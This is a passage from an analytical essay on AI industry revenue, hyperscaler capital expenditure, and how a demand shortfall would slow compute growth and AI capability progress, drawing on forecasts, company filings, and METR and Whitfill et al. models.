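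Only OpenAI's target was too high. This is what we would expect if companies plan for growth that outsiders find hard to believe. OpenAI's error matters more than the outsiders' errors because OpenAI bases its spending plans on its own targets. The revenue figures are also imprecise. OpenAI has declined to explain how it calculates its run rate. When customers buy through cloud companies, OpenAI counts only its own share of the payment, while Anthropic counts the full amount.

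Forrester, a research firm, predicted that companies would put off a quarter of their planned AI spending until 2027. Nobody publishes planned spending, so the forecast is hard to check. Customers did begin to question their AI bills, as Forrester expected, but OpenAI's business revenue doubled in one quarter, which is hard to reconcile with widespread delay.

*An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) describes two ways to read the growth in AI revenue. On the first, each leap in ability may create a new wave of adoption that rises quickly and then flattens, so growth will slow unless there is another leap. ChatGPT produced one wave in 2023, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold, and growth slowed to about threefold the next year. Coding agents, which write and run software on their own, produced another in 2026. On the second reading, new leaps keep arriving before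 the old waves flatten. The paper notes that revenue tripling every year would reach the size of the whole world economy in about six years, so by then either growth must slow or AI must transform the economy.

Recent figures fit a slowdown better. The combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to about $55 billion in the first three months of 2026 and reached $105 billion in August. By the end of November it had grown another 12% to 43%. One poorly received model and one quarter's data aren't enough to establish whether growth is leveling off.

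### What sceptics think AI must earn

Ed Zitron, who writes a newsletter highly critical of the AI industry, doesn't predict that everyone will stop using AI. In *The AI Hater's Manifesto*, Zitron (2026) accepts that language models can speed up small pieces of work and describes using one to fix a problem with his son's Minecraft game. But he argues that they are too unreliable to trust with anything important and cost far too much for what they do. His argument implies a revenue shortfall, which is consistent with the forecasts of slow but lasting adoption.

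In June, Zitron (2026) argued in *AI Is Slowing Down* that the industry needs at least $3 trillion in revenue by the end of 2030. The whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year, according to an estimate cited by You and Bye. If Zitron means $3 trillion in total over 2027 to 2030, revenue would have to grow by about 60% a year from that level. If he means $3 trillion a year by 2030, it would have to nearly double every year. Both rates are below the industry's growth so far, but $3 trillion a year is about 13 times the $225 billion that the expert panel's forecast of work hours might support in the United States.

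The title of Zitron's June article was premature. Anthropic's revenue rose by 47% the next quarter, and OpenAI's run rate rose by about half between June and September before it stopped growing. Zitron also argues that Anthropic must reach its own projection of $174 billion a year by 2029 to pay for the computing it has ordered. Anthropic would have to grow by a little under 40% a year to get there from its third-quarter pace of $68 billion a year. It grew by more than that in the third quarter alone, so its growth could slow a great deal and it would still meet the target.

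## How weak demand would affect AI investment and capability growth

AI companies are more likely to miss their revenue targets than to see people give up on AI, and a revenue shortfall would slow research only after a delay. The companies would first have less cash or have to borrow on worse terms, and would then order fewer chips and data centres. Researchers would get less compute than planned, and new models would improve more slowly. Something else could make up part of the loss at each step, and the whole process could take years.

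### What the largest firms are spending

Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, spend the most on data centres. Investors call them hyperscalers because of the size of their computing operations. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks their capital expenditure forecasts. Free cash flow, in the last column, is the cash a business generates minus its capital expenditure.

| Firm | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast made in October | Free cash flow, third quarter |
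|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | Negative |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | At least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | Positive |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion | |

Microsoft's accounting year starts in July, so its figure may cover a slightly different period. The total is a little over 2% of American GDP, a much smaller share than Britain spent on railways at the height of its railway mania. Some of the money has little to do with AI. Amazon's cloud division accounted for only about two-thirds of the company's spending in the third quarter, and the rest includes warehouses.

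Amazon and Alphabet both expect to spend considerably more in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the four firms will probably spend a trillion dollars together. Microsoft made the one recent cut, lowering its forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late. A lower forecast therefore does not always mean weak demand.

### How much revenue the spending needs

Suppose a firm buys $100 billion of equipment that lasts five years. It has to recover $20 billion of the purchase price each year, and its investors want a 10% return, which is another $10 billion. If 60% of its revenue is left after electricity, staff and other running costs, it needs $30 billion ÷ 0.6, or $50 billion of revenue a year. In general,

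R = (K/n + rK) / m

where K is the cost of the equipment, n its life in years, r the return and m the gross margin, meaning here the share of revenue left before paying for the equipment. Companies usually publish gross margins that already subtract the wear on their equipment, so those figures don't fit the formula directly.

This figure is slightly too high because it applies the 10% to the full $100 billion every year, even after the firm has recovered part of it. The method used for loan repayments gives $44 billion. The table uses the first, simpler formula.

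| Life of the equipment | Margin of 40% | Margin of 60% | Margin of 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $108 billion | $72 billion | $58 billion |
| 4 years | $88 billion | $58 billion | $47 billion |
| 5 years | $75 billion | $50 billion | $40 billion |
| 6 years | $67 billion | $44 billion | $36 billion |

The margin matters at least as much as the lifetime. A price war that cut the margin from 60% to 40% would raise the revenue needed by half, and weak demand would be likely to cause a price war.

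Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its technical spending in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, and the rest on data centres. The equipment generally lasts six years, and the data centres last between seven and 40. If that split holds for all four firms, and the buildings last 20 years on average, the roughly $730 billion of 2026 spending needs about $275 billion of revenue a year at a 60% margin. If the servers last only four years, it needs about $340 billion. A trillion dollars of spending in 2027 would add about $375 billion to the $275 billion.

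The whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. The comparison is a little unfair to the four firms, because some of their new servers support search, advertising and ordinary cloud computing, which already bring in money. But it is also too favorable, because much of the revenue that cloud firms earn from AI comes from AI companies, which have to earn it from their own customers first. Anthropic spent 48 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter. At that rate, if half of the $275 billion had to come from companies like Anthropic, their customers would have to pay them about $285 billion a year.

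### Profits from other businesses

The largest firms can afford AI that loses money because they earn so much from other businesses. Google Services, the part of Alphabet that includes Search and YouTube, took in $96.3 billion in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its operating profit was $39.2 billion. Most of that money would keep coming in even if chatbots lost their appeal.

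However, AI spending has outgrown even this cushion. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital projects in the quarter, 121% of the cash its businesses generated. Over twelve months the four firms' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion to $62 billion. Meta plans to spend about 1.5 times as much on capital projects in 2026 as it has lost at Reality Labs in six years.

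Profits are slow to reveal weak demand, because companies spread the cost of a server over its life. Alphabet's depreciation on property and equipment was $8.4 billion in the quarter, about a sixth of what it spent on new assets, and it will rise for years regardless of demand. Meta's operating profit has already fallen 37% in a year, and its operating margin has fallen from 40% to 20%, though Gerut (2026), in *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion*, attributes part of the decline to legal settlements.

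Cloud customers are buying heavily for now. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion, and its operating profit tripled to $11.1 billion. But some of these customers are AI companies that pay partly with investors' money, and they would be the first to cut back if investors stopped funding them.

### Borrowing, new shares and investors' patience

Alphabet covered its cash gap by borrowing $28.7 billion and selling $12.4 billion of new shares. A year earlier it had been buying its own shares back. OpenAI and Anthropic have no large advertising business to draw on and depend much more on outside money. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March and Anthropic $65 billion in May. If OpenAI received the full amount in cash and kept burning $45 billion a year, that money would last about two years and eight months.

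Investors are getting less patient. Bank of America surveys fund managers every month, and in November a record 38% of the 169 respondents, who manage $461 billion, thought companies were investing too much (John 2026, *Investors slashed tech exposure allocations by most since 2006*, Reuters). More than half, 52%, expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital expenditure within six months. They most often named an AI bubble and a hyperscaler having trouble with its debts as the main dangers to markets.

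*Fund Managers Cut Their Tech Overweight by the Most Since 2006* (2026) also reports that 16% of fund managers wanted companies to raise capital spending, the lowest share since May 2020. The percentage of managers holding more technology stock than normal still exceeded the percentage holding less by 12 points, down from 37 in October.

The survey is good evidence that funding could become harder to get, but weak evidence about customers, whom fund managers observe only indirectly. An earlier market scare did not stop the spending. CBS News' *Big Tech is all in on AI* reports that the Nasdaq fell nearly 3% in a week in June over doubts that AI would earn enough to justify its cost. The four firms' July spending forecasts still totaled at least $720 billion, well above the January figure.

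Governments could replace some of the lost money as investors or customers. Wealth Professional's *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation* lists GIC and Temasek, two investment companies owned by Singapore's government, among the backers of Anthropic's $65 billion round. Governments can also keep a supplier in business by buying from it, as the American military helped to do for Iridium, but the sums in AI are much larger. The American federal government spends well over $100 billion a year on information technology. If $30 billion of that went to AI, it would cover about a tenth of the $275 billion that the 2026 spending requires.

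### Orders placed years ahead

Contracts signed when demand is strong keep construction going for a while after demand weakens. At the end of September, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments, plus $152 billion of leases that had not begun and other obligations. Together these come to $1.08 trillion and extend past 2031, according to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026).

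Anthropic is more exposed. In the amended share filing that Nolan described, it disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. That is about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's pace. Its net loss that quarter was $23.3 billion, again mostly an accounting charge, and its operating loss was $567 million.

A company can be bound to pay much less than the full value of a contract. InterCapital, an investment firm, describes an Anthropic contract to rent computing from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, worth up to $45 billion. Either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to paying only about $3.75 billion at any time. If SpaceX left while chips were scarce, that would be a problem for Anthropic. Other contracts may be stricter, and how easily a company can leave them matters more than their total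 value.

Some AI companies have promised to spend heavily with their own investors. Amazon promised in April to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Disappointing sales at Anthropic could therefore reduce both Amazon's cloud revenue and the value of its stake. Only $5 billion of Amazon's money came upfront, and the rest depends on milestones, so Anthropic could receive less funding just when weak sales make it more necessary.

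Cancelled plans would have an upside for anyone still training models. Cloud firms with idle data centres would cut prices, as the owners of unused fibre did, so a laboratory that still had funding could rent more compute for the same budget. Weak sales would also free some chips, because a company serving fewer customers can give more of its machines to researchers. Neither effect would last if nobody replaced the chips as they aged.

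### From chip orders to compute

When capital expenditure falls, compute grows more slowly, and it shrinks only if firms spend too little to replace worn-out machines.

Suppose that chips deliver 40% more compute per dollar each year. The four firms spent 84% more in the third quarter than a year earlier, so they are buying about 2.58 times as much compute each year as the year before (1.84 × 1.4). If they have kept up that growth rate for several years, the 2026 purchases make up about 61% of the compute now installed. The table shows how much compute different levels of spending in 2027 would add, ignoring any chips the firms retire.

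| Spending in 2027 | Units bought in 2027 | Units installed by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises to $1 trillion | 117 | 217 |
| Stays at about $730 billion | 85 | 185 |
| Falls by half | 43 | 143 |

Halving the spending would be a brutal correction, enough to bankrupt some suppliers. Even so, installed compute would grow by 43% that year.

Compute still compounds when its growth slows. A hundredfold increase takes ln(100) / ln(g) years, where g is the yearly growth factor.

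| Yearly growth in compute | Roughly what it corresponds to | Years to grow a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | Training runs of leading models up to 2024 | 3.3 |
| 2.58 times | Spending up 84% a year | 4.9 |
| 2 times | Spending up 43% a year | 6.6 |
| 1.62 times | Spending up 16% a year | 9.5 |
| 1.4 times | Flat spending | 13.7 |

A fall from fourfold to twofold growth therefore delays a hundredfold increase by 3.3 years. The row for 16% growth comes from a Goldman Sachs model, cited by Wang and Chen, that assumes no crisis. In that model, AI capital expenditure rises from $765 billion in 2026 to $1.6 trillion in 2031, or about 16% a year. So compute growth would slow a good deal even if customers behaved as the bank expects, and only the slowdown beyond that would be the result of weak demand. These figures cover the whole industry, and a leading laboratory's training runs can grow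 faster for some years by taking a larger share of the total.

### From compute to more capable models

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how slower growth in computing power would affect AI capabilities. It measures capability by time horizon, a metric from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of software task it can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long skilled people take to do the task. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

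In the model, the time horizon Y depends on effective training compute, A × C, where C is the computation used for training and A measures how well the algorithms use it. Better algorithms come from research, and research needs compute for experiments. If the two uses of compute grow together, the equations reduce to

growth of Y = γ(1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

where growth means the yearly change in the logarithm. The number γ, about 0.45, measures how strongly the horizon responds to training compute. The ratio λ/β, about 0.95 in an earlier estimate for OpenAI, measures how strongly algorithms respond to research. Multiplying out gives about 0.89. If compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon grows about 3.4-fold, close to METR's trend. If compute merely doubles, the horizon grows about 1.85-fold and takes nearly 14 months to double. Halving the growth of compute halves the growth of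 the horizon.

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how slower compute growth would delay AI capabilities, using OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which The Information reported in 2025. In those projections, spending growth slows from about 2028. Systems that complete month-long tasks half the time would then arrive in 2033, four years later than if compute had kept growing at its earlier rate. For systems that complete them 80% of the time, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones would be delayed more because more of the progress toward them would happen during the slowdown.

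The evidence for the model is thin in places. Time horizon and compute both rose along nearly straight lines on a logarithmic chart, but anything else that grew steadily over those years, such as staff numbers, would have done the same. As a check, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. A single slope explained about 91% of the variation in time horizon within each group of results, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently developers had trained the models. Whitfill and colleagues say this is not decisive because it covers only two families.

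Some evidence also suggests that returns to compute diminish at the top end. When the model allows for that, the delay for week-long tasks rises from two years to seven.

Whitfill and colleagues take the path of compute spending as given, but Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) calculates investment within the model. It combines models of how compute improves AI, how AI automates work, and how the economy grows. Expanding quickly costs extra, so investment can't jump immediately. Users can choose the assumptions in an online version, which makes GATE useful for comparing scenarios. However, its results for weak demand depend on what the user assumes about how readily AI replaces paid work.

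In both models, progress depends heavily on compute. Whitfill and colleagues also assume that progress never becomes self-sustaining through software alone. That assumption was contestable in 2025 and is more so now.

### When AI does the research

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time-horizon measure, predicted that limits on compute would slow progress somewhat. It also predicted that AI would speed up progress by automating a substantial part of AI research once time horizons reached tens of hours.

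The second effect has begun. METR (2026) used internal data in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* to estimate that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks AI help with research caused most of the speed-up. Outsiders can't fully check this because Anthropic withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Anthropic's spending on compute also grew very fast over the same period, so outsiders can't easily separate its effect from that of AI help.

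OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports the company's pretraining loss over time. This loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025. Under the usual scaling laws, each further improvement takes a larger multiple of compute, so the fall should have slowed. Bigger budgets alone are therefore unlikely to explain the speedup, and better methods probably account for much of it. It is less clear how much of the improvement in methods came from AI systems doing research and how much from human researchers.

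Whitfill and colleagues' appendix offers a way to estimate how far such help could replace money. It adds research staff to the model, with about two-thirds of the weight in algorithmic research going to labour and one-third to compute. The formula becomes

growth of Y = γ × (1.31 × growth of compute + 0.64 × growth of research labour)

OpenAI's staff had been growing 1.6-fold a year. If that continued, cutting compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year would reduce the growth of the horizon by about 45%, hardly less than before. AI agents can also do research, but to make up for the slower compute growth, total research labour from people and agents would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year.

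If a laboratory doubled the compute for its agents each year, and the same work took 3.5 times less compute each year, it might be able to run seven times as many agents each year. No company could hire people that fast. The 3.5 is Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of yearly algorithmic progress, with a range from about 2 to 37. At the bottom of that range, the number of agents would grow only fourfold a year, and AI progress would slow.

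This calculation assumes that agents already do most of the research and that extra researchers can make up for missing chips. If every promising idea needs a large experiment, a laboratory with seven times as many agents would mostly have more experiments waiting for the same machines. The doubling that METR measured at Anthropic doesn't show whether extra researchers can make up for a chip shortage, because it happened while compute was plentiful, and nobody has yet observed AI-assisted research during a shortage.

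The agents also need compute, which costs money. A laboratory short of cash would have to choose between running agents for its own research and selling the same capacity to customers. In a mild shortfall, it could run the agents on capacity that customers weren't using. In a severe one, with lenders gone and contracts ending, research would compete for capacity with the only business still bringing in revenue.

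Research can also help revenue recover by producing another advance like the coding agents of 2026. If the compute ordered in 2026 and early 2027 is enough to produce one, demand may return before lower spending has much effect on models. Otherwise, slower progress would delay products that might have brought customers back, giving investors another reason to cut spending.
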